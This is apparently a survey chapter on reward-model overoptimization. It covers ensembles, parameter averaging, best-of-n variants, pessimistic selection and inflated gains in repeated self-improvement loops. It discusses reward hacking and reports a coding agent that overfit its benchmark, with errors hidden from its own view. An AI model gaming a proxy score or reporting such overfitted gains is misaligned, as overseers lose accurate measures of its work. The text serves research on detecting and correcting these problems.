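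With up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles raised the final true value by up to about 30% over single models when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, true value still peaked and then fell under the mean, but it did not fall under the minimum or under a rule that subtracted a multiple of the variance among the members. The differences between the rules were small, though. At 12,500 candidates, the candidate chosen using the mean beat a single model's choice on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance rule.

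Ensembles helped more with noisy labels even though every member had trained on the same wrong ones, probably because wrong labels also make training runs diverge. The members disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy, and averaging can remove the errors caused by this disagreement. The downturn under the mean suggests that some of the damage from wrong labels remained. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025) describes a similar pattern with ensembles of ten small models, whose advantage shrank once fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong.

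In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced the downturn but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably worsening the results. With a single reward model, eliminating the downturn required a weight of 0.2, which made the results considerably worse. Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped noticeably, and adding a fifth helped little.

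The two papers differ mostly in which errors they could detect. When a reward model defines true value, any weakness it shares with the ensemble counts as quality. If both score long answers highly, long answers are good by definition. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons, added PaLM 2 as a second judge, and read the outputs for odd patterns. PaLM 2's ratings showed quality falling during reinforcement learning in more cases than the ratings from the judge trained on the same comparisons. Randomly flipped labels are also easier to average out than the mistakes of tired or hurried raters, who may all favor the longer answer. The optimistic result is therefore good evidence that ensembles reduce model-specific error, but it provides little evidence about systematic error.

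### Cheaper ensembles

Running five reward models takes five times as much compute as running one, and giving each a different pretraining seed requires pretraining five language models. Many developers instead put several small output layers on one shared model, or give each reward model its own low-rank adapter, a small set of parameters added to the shared model. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten output layers on one shared model still disagreed meaningfully after training on the same data. According to the survey of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), adapters protect against reward hacking better than simple output layers do. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several of these designs and finds that the size and starting point of the underlying model matter most, and that models already tuned to score responses are better starting points. But reward models built this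 way all have the shared model's errors, which caused much of the inflation in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment.

Another approach is to average the models' parameters instead of their scores. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pretrained model, with different settings and data orders, and averaged each parameter across them. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. Averaging works only because the shared pretraining keeps the models similar enough.

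Averaging parameters also seems to weaken memorized noise. When Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, the parameter average fitted the wrong labels less closely than the score average did, and it was slightly more accurate on new kinds of summary. They explain this with a simplified two-layer network, in which a feature affects the score only if one layer detects it and the next layer uses it. If a share $p$ of training runs learn the feature, averaging scores gives it a weight of $p$, but averaging parameters multiplies two averages and gives it $p^2$. A quirk that one run in five learns therefore keeps 20% of its influence when scores are averaged and 4% when parameters are. A mistake that every run learns has $p = 1$ and keeps all of its influence with either method.

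In reinforcement learning, a language model trained against an average of six reward models beat one trained against a single reward model up to 79.4% of the time. The judge was the same language model that had labeled the training comparisons, so this test would not reveal its biases. Averaging ten models delayed the downturn further but did not raise the peak. The comparison with averaged scores used only two models to limit cost.

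A policy can overfit to an ensemble even when the ensemble's members come from different companies, which would seem the best protection against shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an ensemble of four language models from different families, including the one in training, that judged whether solutions to mathematics problems were right. The combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's, but with long enough training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

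Afrin and Shihab had a more favorable result for best-of-n. They used five existing reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The mean of the five models' scores picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the models did individually (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points), and it overstated the quality of the chosen answer less. None of the more elaborate ways of weighting the models clearly beat the plain mean at picking correct answers. However, the language model that wrote the answers was very weak, and only 3% of its answers were correct.

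### What disagreement can reveal

An ensemble also shows how much its members disagree about a response, but agreement does not show that the score is right, because the members share the same systematic error. For five models in the running example, the average variance among the scores for one letter is 0.48, four-fifths of the model-specific variance, whether the systematic variance is 0.4 or 4.

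Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can get around this. Suppose all five models give a letter 2.5. The letter may be worth 2.5, or it may be worth 1 and every model may overrate it by 1.5. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires outside evidence, such as people's judgments, or further assumptions.

Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, tested the point with simulated survey respondents instead of reward models. Six language models estimated how people in 12 countries had answered 60 opinion questions, and their estimates were compared with real survey results. The models shared 58% of the error variance. When one estimate was off by more than 10 percentage points and another was not, the models disagreed more about the bad one 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For estimated differences between two countries, the figure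 was 87%.

Differences did better because much of the shared error was the same in every country and cancelled out. Comparing two letters for the same prompt also cancels some shared error, but if the reward models all score lists too highly, that error remains when only one letter has a list.

Zerhoudi then used the real answers from seven countries to estimate the shared error on each question, and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The disagreement among the models stayed the same, since the correction shifted all their estimates by the same amount. So a moderate amount of human data revealed a large part of the error that the disagreement did not show.

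Disagreement is still useful for deciding what people should check first. In Zerhoudi's country comparisons, 63.7% of the estimates certain enough to classify were wrong. Setting aside the fifth of the comparisons with the most disagreement lowered that share to 54.8%, so most of the remaining classifiable estimates were still wrong. Disagreement may be less informative for reward models. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and choosing new comparisons by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

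A developer who uses disagreement this way should therefore also have people judge some high-scoring responses on which all the models agree. *Judging the Judges* (2026), on training with several language models as judges, warns that automatically discarding contested responses could remove cases where one judge has correctly noticed a safety problem that the others missed.

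## Limiting the search and penalising uncertain scores

Developers can also change how the system uses the reward model's scores, without retraining that model or adding another. They can search less, by drawing fewer candidates or favoring high scores less strongly, or they can lower the scores of responses that the reward model has little basis for judging. Either change can leave the user with a worse response.

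### What a smaller search costs

In the running example, cutting the search from 16 candidates to four lowers the expected disappointment and the letter's average true value, each from 1.25 to 0.73. The score is more accurate, but the user gets a worse letter. Halving the winning score, as the correction with a prior does, removes the expected disappointment and keeps the better letter.

A KL penalty involves the same trade-off. In the running example, ideal reinforcement learning with a penalty of weight $\tau$ raises the average score to $2/\tau$. A weight of 0.8 gives an average score of 2.50 and an average true value of 1.25, the same as best-of-16. Doubling the weight to 1.6 halves the score, the true value and the disappointment. No rule that uses only the scores can reduce the expected disappointment without reducing the expected true value by the same amount, because a letter's expected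 true value is half its score whichever rule picked it.

Searching less gives the user a better response only where quality starts to fall as the search grows. Yu and colleagues found a severe decline of this kind on BIG-Bench Hard, where a smaller search would have helped a great deal. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to stop training early or strengthen the KL penalty. But a strong penalty can worsen the results, as it did with the single reward model in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

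### Whether there is only one peak

The best search size is easier to find if true value has only one peak. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, true value either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. They apply it to best-of-n and to other methods that steadily shift probability towards higher-scoring responses.

Their argument uses the rank curve $Q(u)$, the average true value of responses at rank $u$. The value of best-of-n changes with $n$ at the rate

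$$V'(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

The term in brackets is negative below a certain rank and positive above it. With 10 candidates, that rank is at about the 90th percentile. A slightly larger search selects responses below it less often and responses above it more often. Khalaf and colleagues reason that because the term changes sign only once as the rank increases, $V'(n)$ can change sign only once as the search grows.

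Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem too broadly. They rely on a mathematical result for a fixed function, but the boundary moves as $n$ grows. A counterexample is $Q(u) = 28u - 50u^2 + 26u^3$, which is positive and bounded, as the theorem requires. Average true value rises from 3.83 for a single draw to 4.07 for the best of two, falls to 3.79 for the best of 10, and rises again to 3.95 for the best of 100. They also classify curves by whether $Q$ is rising or falling at the lowest and highest ranks, and by that test true value should rise throughout in this example.

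A safer rule, from Gui and colleagues, is that the best-of-n curve has no more turns than $Q$. In the counterexample, $Q$ turns twice.

Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall of true value the "winner's curse". The name merges two problems that can occur separately, a winning score that is too high and a search that makes the winner worse. Their formal definition covers only the second, so the running example has no curse under it, even though the winner's score is twice the letter's true value.

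### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is the candidate's score. Suppose three letters score 2.5, 2.0 and 0. With $\tau = 0.5$, their chances of being picked are 73%, 27% and 0.5%. A very small $\tau$ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one makes all the candidates about equally likely.

The developer has to set both $n$ and $\tau$. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose Best-of-Poisson, which has one setting, $\mu$. For each prompt, the system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, generates that many candidates and returns the one with the highest score. With $\mu = 15$, it generates 16 candidates on average, but sometimes 10 or 22.

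Best-of-Poisson's randomness brings it very close to the ideal solution with a KL penalty, provided the scores are first converted to ranks. Its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than the minimum for the same average rank. A developer can therefore try different penalty strengths by changing $\mu$, without training a new language model for each.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made higher scores mean lower true value, but only among the top-scoring responses. When this affected the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best $\tau$ gave about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n with around 50 or more candidates. They also trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels. Soft best-of-n again reached the peak without the later fall. When a reward model was misleading throughout,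 the best setting was to ignore it and choose at random.

The practical gains may be modest. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement over ordinary best-of-n as limited, probably because best-of-n already stays close to the original model unless the number of candidates is very large. Gui and colleagues found that a cap on the search, set using held-out prompts, did about as well as soft selection.

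### Finding the stopping point from labels

HedgeTune, also by Khalaf and colleagues, calculates the best setting from a sample of responses with both scores and true values. It converts the scores to ranks, estimates $Q$ and looks for the setting where slightly more selection would bring no gain. For best-of-n, this means solving $V'(n) = 0$.

In the earlier example, true value climbs steadily over the bottom 99% of ranks and the top 1% of responses are worthless. The solution there is $n \approx 9.5$, and searches of 9 and 10 candidates are equally good. The developer fixes $n$ and solves for $\tau$ in soft best-of-n, and solves for $\mu$ in Best-of-Poisson.

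The true values can come from people, or from a judge that is too expensive to use on every request. The calibration happens only once, but it is valid only for the language model and the kind of prompt in the sample. $V'(n)$ is zero at the bottom of a curve as well as at the top, so if true value falls and then rises, the equation's solution is the worst search size. Plotting the whole curve from the same labels avoids this mistake.

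### Choosing by a lower bound

Searching less treats all high scores with the same suspicion. Pessimistic selection instead lowers each score according to its own uncertainty and chooses the response with the highest result:

$$\text{choose the response with the highest } s_i - k\,\sigma_i.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the error in response $i$'s score, and $k$ sets how cautious the adjustment is. The adjusted score is a lower confidence bound, which the true value should exceed with a chosen probability. Pessimistic maximum likelihood and the ensemble rule that subtracts the standard deviation from the mean work in much the same way.

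The penalty can change which letter wins only if some scores are more uncertain than others. In the running example, all the scores are equally uncertain, so each drops by the same amount and the same letter wins. In the example of the two graded letters, one scored 2.0 with an error of 0.5, and the other 2.5 with an error of 1.41. With $k = 1$, their bounds are 1.5 and 1.09, so the first letter wins, as it did with the prior.

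However, treating a lower bound as a forecast can lead to worse choices. For a letter that scores 2.50 in the running example, the usual 95% bound is 2.50 − 1.64, or 0.86. The letter's true value will be below this 29% of the time instead of 5%, because the bound doesn't account for how rare good letters are. Calculating the bound from the posterior distribution corrects the error rate, but it gives 0.09 for a letter worth 1.25 on average. If the alternative were a standard letter worth 0.5, a developer who treated this bound as a forecast would send the standard letter and lose 0.75 on average.

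Pessimism can also lead to choosing the candidate with the lower posterior mean. Suppose eight readers give one letter an average grade of 1.25 and a single reader gives another 3.6. With the same prior as before, their posterior means are 1.0 and 1.2, and their posterior standard deviations are 0.45 and 0.82. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.55 and 0.38, so we would choose the first letter, which is 0.2 worse on average. But the chance of sending a letter worse than the average draft would be 1% instead of 7%. Accepting a lower average to reduce that risk may be reasonable if a bad letter could lead to someone losing their home, but it doesn't correct the optimizer's curse.

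Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, show how large the loss can get. If one option is known to be worth exactly 0 and several others are each worth 2 on average with a standard deviation of 1, then every option has a lower bound of 0 at $k = 2$. If the tie goes to the certain option, the decision maker gives up 2 on average to avoid a 2% chance of a loss. In their simulations, no value of $k$ brought the pessimistic rule they tested closer to the best option than choosing the highest posterior mean did. They measured closeness by the shortfall that the chosen option would stay within 90% of the time, rather than by the average shortfall. They agree that a lower bound is the right tool when the aim is to limit how bad the chosen option can be.

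The case for pessimism is stronger when the prior is unknown. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) compare three rules for choosing an option using a fixed dataset. The pessimistic rule subtracts a margin from each estimate, the neutral rule leaves it unchanged, and the optimistic rule adds a margin. All three have essentially the same worst-case guarantee. Any rule that does as well as possible on some problems does arbitrarily worse than the best available rule on others.

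Whether a pessimistic or an optimistic rule works better depends on which options the data cover well. The pessimistic rule does well if at least one good option is well measured. The optimistic rule does well if all the options worse than some good one are well measured, because the decision maker can then rule them out, but this condition is harder to meet. If a random subset of 16 options is well measured, the pessimistic rule has the better guarantee at least 94% of the time. For the same reason, caution makes sense in best-of-n if a language model's ordinary responses include good ones, but the case for it is much weaker if the developer is hoping for a rare, brilliant response.

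### Limiting the influence of extreme scores

A lower bound needs an uncertainty estimate for each response, which reward models don't normally provide. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simpler measure, the average squared error of the scores over ordinary responses from the language model. This average can be small even if the error on a rare response is large. If one response in 10,000 is worthless but scores 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, it adds only 0.0001 to the average.

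Their method, inference-time pessimism, limits how much a high score can raise a response's probability. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in probability. The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by

$$\max\left(0, \frac{s - c}{\tau}\right),$$

where the constant $c$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This factor grows in a straight line with the score, while the factor under a KL penalty grows exponentially.

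To compare the KL and chi-squared solutions, suppose ordinary responses score 0.5 and are worth 0.5, and the worthless response that scores 1 has an original probability of one in 10,000. With a penalty weight of 0.05, the KL solution multiplies the worthless response's probability, relative to the others, by about 22,000, so that response makes up 69% of the output. The chi-squared solution multiplies its probability by 11, so it appears about once in 900 responses. If the rare response were excellent instead, it would still appear only about once in 900 responses, because its score would be the same.

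To apply this without training, the system draws a batch of candidates and estimates $c$ from their scores. It then goes through candidates in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its factor, and returns the first one it accepts. This requires samples from the language model but not the probability of each response. A larger batch brings the result closer to the ideal solution without strengthening the selection, so the developer can set the amount of computation and the degree of caution separately.

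Huang and colleagues prove bounds on how far each method can fall short of a target, such as always giving a right answer. Let $\varepsilon$ be the square root of the average squared error, and let $C$ measure how much more probable the language model would have to make the target responses. If a quarter of its answers are right, $C$ is 4. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$\text{best-of-}n:\ \frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}, \qquad\qquad \text{inference-time pessimism}:\ \varepsilon\sqrt{C}.$$

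As $n$ grows, the first term in the best-of-n bound shrinks because the search is more likely to include a good response, but the second grows because the search finds more badly overrated ones. Even with the best $n$, making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller improves this bound by a factor of only about 4.6, compared with 10 for pessimism. No method can guarantee much better than the pessimism bound, but reaching it requires choosing $\tau$ to suit $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which developers usually don't know.

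In the experiments, the language model Phi-3-Mini answered questions from three tasks, with four reward models and up to 8,192 candidates. Pessimism had higher average accuracy than best-of-n in eight of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, though many differences were within the margin of error. It helped most with weak reward models. On GSM8K with OASST, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than the language model alone, while pessimism was 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-n improved accuracy on the same task slightly more than pessimism did, by 13.1% against 12.4%.

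This comparison favors pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best setting for pessimism but did not look for the best $n$ for best-of-n. They also point out that when answers are either right or wrong, their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ does nearly as well as pessimism.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose the strength of this limit separately for each prompt. They give a response with score $s$ the weight

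$$\left[1 + (\alpha - 1)\,\frac{s}{\tau}\right]^{1/(\alpha - 1)}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this weight approaches the exponential weight of soft best-of-n, and at $\alpha = 2$ it is linear in the score. A response that scores $10\tau$ gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores 0 when $\alpha$ is close to 1, 36 times when $\alpha$ is 1.5, and 11 times when $\alpha$ is 2.

The method sets $\alpha$ based on how closely the highest scores cluster near the maximum. If many candidates score near the top, it moves $\alpha$ towards 2. If high scores are rare, it moves $\alpha$ towards 1, so that a standout candidate has a better chance. Hsu and colleagues call the crowded case "heavy-tailed", but the term here describes the scores, not the heavy-tailed errors that cause downturns.

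In tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 candidates, the method generally reached higher true values than the fixed linear rule and avoided the declines of best-of-n. According to the paper, the estimate of crowding is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and can go wrong when scores fall into several clusters. A more basic limit, which ensembles share, is that the scores alone don't show how much of them is error.

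### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty for each response. Their penalty, "caution", reverses "curiosity", a technique that rewards a learning system for exploring situations it cannot yet predict.

One method trains a second, smaller network to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for a response. The training data are ordinary responses from the language model, with no human labels. The network predicts the features of familiar kinds of response well and those of unfamiliar kinds badly, so its squared error serves as a measure of uncertainty. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from each response's score and picks the response with the highest result.

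The second network was trained only on GSM8K and then tested on harder tasks as well. The table compares the results with the penalty to the earlier OASST results with 512 candidates. Using the penalty alone means choosing the most familiar response and ignoring its score.

| Task | Score alone | Penalty alone | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
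| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

Subtracting the uncertainty penalty from the reward model's score worked best on GSM8K. On the two harder tasks, this still did better than using the score alone, but using only the penalty worked better still because the reward model's scores were misleading.

The penalty has to use the reward model's own features. When Yu and colleagues instead trained the second network to predict the output of a random network, as an older curiosity method does, accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded 75% at 512 candidates. A more accurate second network did slightly worse, because it learned to predict unfamiliar responses as well as familiar ones.

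Some of the penalty's benefit may come from demoting badly formatted responses. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. They think the format probably made it unfamiliar. A simple format check might catch many such responses, and the experiments don't separate the effect of catching bad formatting from a more general ability to detect unreliable scores.

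Their theory explains how a penalty can improve the choice even without a downturn. They assume that the features of a response are normally distributed and that true value depends on only some of them, while the reward model also gives weight to irrelevant ones. Ordinary best-of-n then keeps improving as the search grows, but reaches only a fixed fraction of the best available value, equal to the square root of the reliability. In the running example, this fraction is 0.71, because the winner is worth 1.25 and the best of the 16 letters is worth 1.77.

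In this model, the size of the irrelevant features shows how large the error in a score could be. Penalizing that size favors responses whose scores are nearly accurate, and as the search grows, the fraction approaches 1. This result depends on the assumption that unfamiliar features never make a response better. The penalty would count against a letter that is good because it makes an unusual argument.

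### What each method needs, and confident mistakes

The methods differ in the information they need and in how they treat a familiar kind of response that the reward model confidently overrates.

| Method | What the developer needs | Effect on a familiar, overrated response |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller search or soft selection, set by HedgeTune | True values for a sample of responses | Selects it less often, along with other high-scoring responses |
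| KL penalty in training | The original model's probabilities, and true values to set the weight | Little restraint if the original model already produces it often |
| Inference-time pessimism | Samples from the original model, and true values to set the weight | Limits how much more often it appears |
| Caution | Access to the reward model's features, ordinary responses, and true values to set the strength | Little or no penalty |
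| Best-of-Tails | Many scores for each prompt, and true values to check the settings | Depends on the other scores, not on the error |

Only the first method uses true values to measure where selection goes wrong. The others use them mainly to adjust the strength of a penalty, and a developer who looked only at scores could choose almost any strength.

A penalty for uncertainty can make a confident mistake more damaging. Suppose a reward model has seen thousands of letters with lists and overrates them all by 1. A letter with a list is worth 0.5 but scores 1.5, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.3. A more unusual letter is worth 1.2 and scores 1.2, with an uncertainty of 0.5. The worse letter leads by 0.3 on the raw scores, and by 0.5 after the system subtracts the uncertainties.

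## Measuring progress when selection is repeated

Developers often keep the highest-scoring of several versions of a system, revise it, test the revisions against it and keep the best again. From the second round on, the baseline is a version that was chosen for its high score, so that score is probably too high.

In the running example, the best of 16 letters scores 2.50 on average and is worth 1.25. Suppose the system drafts 16 more, and the best of these has the same averages. If the developer gives only the old winner a fresh, independent score, that score averages 1.25, so the new winner looks 1.25 better even though the two letters are equally good on average. If the old winner keeps its original score, both scores are inflated by the same amount on average, and the measured gain correctly averages zero. Keeping the letter with the higher score is then the same as best-of-32, which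 gives a letter that scores 2.93 on average and is worth 1.46.

This works because the second batch is unrelated to the first. In practice, the new versions are usually revisions of the winner, so they may inherit whatever made its score too high. The one-round formula, the posterior mean and sample splitting all assume that a candidate's error is unrelated to how the candidate was produced. With sample splitting, the second half of the data stops being independent once its results influence what the developers try next.

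### Overfitting a test set without training on it

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how much reusing a test set can inflate scores, even when the data contain nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 random variables and random labels for 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. A simulated analyst kept a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then combined 500 of these variables into a classifier by simple vote. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier can do better than 50% on new data.

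About 500 of the 10,000 variables pass both checks by luck. Their correlations with the test labels average about 0.015, which is negligible for a single variable, but together they add up to a signal of 7.6 against noise with a standard deviation of 22.4. That is enough to explain the 63% accuracy on the test labels.

A more recent case comes from *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers. A coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on only 32. It had data from six models, and for each method it tried, it saw only the average error when predicting each model from the other five. Over 34 methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. The error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

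In both cases, the two failures are hard to separate. Each step selects among noisy scores, as in the optimizer's curse. But the search also acts as a learning algorithm with the test set as its training data, so the final method overfits in the ordinary sense, fitting accidents of the test data that don't recur elsewhere.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Litao Hu and Yutong Tang studied repeated selection in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In each round, a Qwen language model receives its current instruction, a description of the task and four mistakes, and writes four new instructions. The loop tests them on a small set of selection items, usually the same ones every round, and adopts the best if it beats the current instruction. The study uses 600 held-out items to measure how good the instructions are. The tasks are sorting questions into 50 types (TREC),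 sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

Most rewrites made the instruction worse. On TREC, the first rewrites of a one-sentence instruction usually helped, but across the tasks only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction. A loop at that stage has more chances to adopt a bad change than a good one.

Hu and Tang write the measured gain of rewrite $k$ as

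$$\hat{g}_k = g_k + c + \eta_k,$$

where $g_k$ is the true gain, $c$ is an error that all four rewrites share and $\eta_k$ is a separate error for each. The shared error arises because all four face the same baseline on the same items. If the current instruction happened to do well on those items, all four rewrites look worse by the same amount. This can't change which rewrite looks best, but it can change whether the loop adopts it. In their experiments, each kind of error made up roughly half of the error variance.

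Adopting only the changes that appear to help adds further bias when most changes are harmful. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points, and the error in the measured gain has a standard deviation of 5 points. The rewrite will appear to be an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the error averages 7.6 points, so the average measured gain is 2.6 points even though accuracy fell by 5.

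Hu and Tang predicted the size of the overstatement by using pilot runs to estimate how good rewrites usually are. With 16 selection items, the changes that loops adopted in the first round overstated their gains by an average of 9.1 points, compared with the predicted 9.0. The average overstatement was 3.2 points with 64 items, compared with the predicted 3.8, and 0.1 with 256 items, compared with the predicted 1.3. The agreement holds only on average. For the smallest model with 16 items, the overstatement was 1.9 points on TREC instead of the predicted 5.9, and 12.9 on Banking77 instead of 7.0, though each of these figures comes from only four to six changes.

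### Whole runs

The model's predictions apply only to the first round, before any decision has used the selection items. For whole runs, Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses in advance and ran each loop eight times with different random seeds. The table shows the results for simple acceptance, which adopts the best rewrite whenever it scores higher than the current instruction. Inflation is the final instruction's score on the selection items minus its held-out accuracy. All figures are in percentage points.

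| Model size and task | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

With 16 items in the selection set, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points for 256 items. The Banking77 loops with 16 items would have looked successful to their developers because their scores rose by 12.5 points, even though true accuracy fell slightly. A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but had no clear benefit on the other two tasks.

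Two rules more careful than simple acceptance did not improve the outcome. One, a Bayes rule, adopts the rewrite with the highest posterior mean if that mean and the measured gain are both positive. With 16 items, its loops ended 2.1 points below simple acceptance (95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above). The other, select-then-confirm, picks a rewrite on half of the items and adopts it only if it also wins on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below simple acceptance, a difference that could be due to chance.

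Yet the Bayes rule had worked on isolated decisions. When Hu and Tang replayed single rounds with 16 fresh items each time, the rule gained 0.77 points per decision over simple acceptance, mainly by adopting changes in 8% of rounds instead of 44%. The replay satisfied the rule's assumptions, unlike the loops. Select-then-confirm has a similar weakness because it reuses the same confirming half in every round.

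The overstatement also occurs with stronger models and better starting points. When the newer Qwen3.5-4B started from an already good instruction, the average reported gains from loops with 16 items were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the true changes were −1.5 and 0.2. With GEPA, a widely used tool for improving prompts, the reported gain on Banking77 with 16 items was 18.8 points, and the true gain was 1.2.

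### Lock-in

To explain why simple acceptance held up so well, Hu and Tang suggest that a lucky baseline may protect the loop from some bad changes, an effect they call lock-in. Suppose the current instruction is right on 60% of all questions but got 12 of the 16 selection items right, or 75%. A rewrite that is right on 65% of all questions must get at least 13 items right to replace it. If the rewrite's luck is unrelated to the baseline's, it has a 13% chance of reaching that score. If both instructions were tested on 16 fresh items, the rewrite would have about a 54% chance of beating the current instruction.

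The same hurdle keeps harmful rewrites, which are more common, from being adopted. This would explain why the measured gains from changes adopted against an earlier winner were only 5.2 points too high with 16 items, compared with the 9.7 points predicted by the model for fresh items. These smaller errors still add up, because each one further inflates the baseline score.

In one small experiment, loops that drew a new selection set every round adopted 33 changes instead of 16, but their final true gain was lower, at 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This fits the idea that lock-in is useful, but the experiment had only three runs of each kind on one task, and the loops with new selection sets also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

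It is less clear whether lock-in makes loops miss real improvements. In the later rounds of the runs that scored every rewrite on held-out items, 16% of rewrites had a positive held-out gain, but only 1.7% beat the baseline on the selection items. But most of the missed gains were below 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero with 600 items. Hu and Tang did not vary how lucky the baseline's score was while holding everything else fixed, so lock-in remains a hypothesis.

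### An audit with unused items

A much simpler measure corrects the reported gain, though it doesn't improve the choice of instruction. The developer sets aside 64 items that play no part in selection, then scores the first and current instructions on them. The difference is an unbiased estimate of the total gain, regardless of the number of rounds or the rule the loop used. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 20-round loop uses if it tests four rewrites per round on 16 items each.

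Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops' own reports were 10.8 points too high on average, and the audit removed this bias. A single audit was still typically off by 5.7 points, almost as much as the average true gain of 6.2. With 128 audit items, the typical error was 4.4 points. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred audit items.

Shrinking each reported gain by a reliability estimated from the loop's own scores needs no extra items. This also removed most of the average bias, but the typical error was 10.7 points. The scores show how much the rewrites' separate errors vary, but not how much luck the baseline has accumulated.

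The audit works only while its items play no part in choosing instructions. A developer who reverts to an earlier instruction after seeing the audit result has used the items for selection and needs new ones to measure the next gain.

### Limiting what a reused test reveals

If fresh items are scarce, another approach is to limit how much information the search gets from the old ones. Dwork and colleagues support this with a simple counting argument. Suppose a test has a one-in-a-million chance of approving a bad change that was chosen independently of the test items. After ten yes-or-no answers, there are 1,024 possible histories, each leading to a particular next proposal. The chance that the test wrongly approves the proposal actually made is therefore at most about one in 1,000. After 20 answers there are over a million histories, and the guarantee is worthless. Detailed scores weaken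 the guarantee much faster than yes-or-no answers do.

Their algorithm, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns about the test set. The analyst uses the training data freely but can query the test set only through the algorithm. If a result is about the same on both sets, the algorithm returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test result with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering queries. The number of queries it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, provided that few of them expose overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy, although Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings than their proof requires.

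Worst-case arguments like these can exaggerate the danger. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews several explanations for why reused benchmarks often remain more reliable than the theory suggests. One is that a model cannot have absorbed much from a test set if a short description is enough to explain the model to an expert who has never seen the test results. The instructions in Hu and Tang's loops were at most 180 words long, but that was not short enough with 16 selection items.

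*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the counting argument to self-improvement loops. Its method, REUSE, reports to the loop only which change it accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows. If each round has four candidates and the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run is limited to 5%, the limits on individual comparisons become very strict. In round 20, after three acceptances, the permitted error for one comparison is about 2 in 100 billion. A candidate would need at least 36 wins and no losses against the baseline, which is impossible with 16 items.

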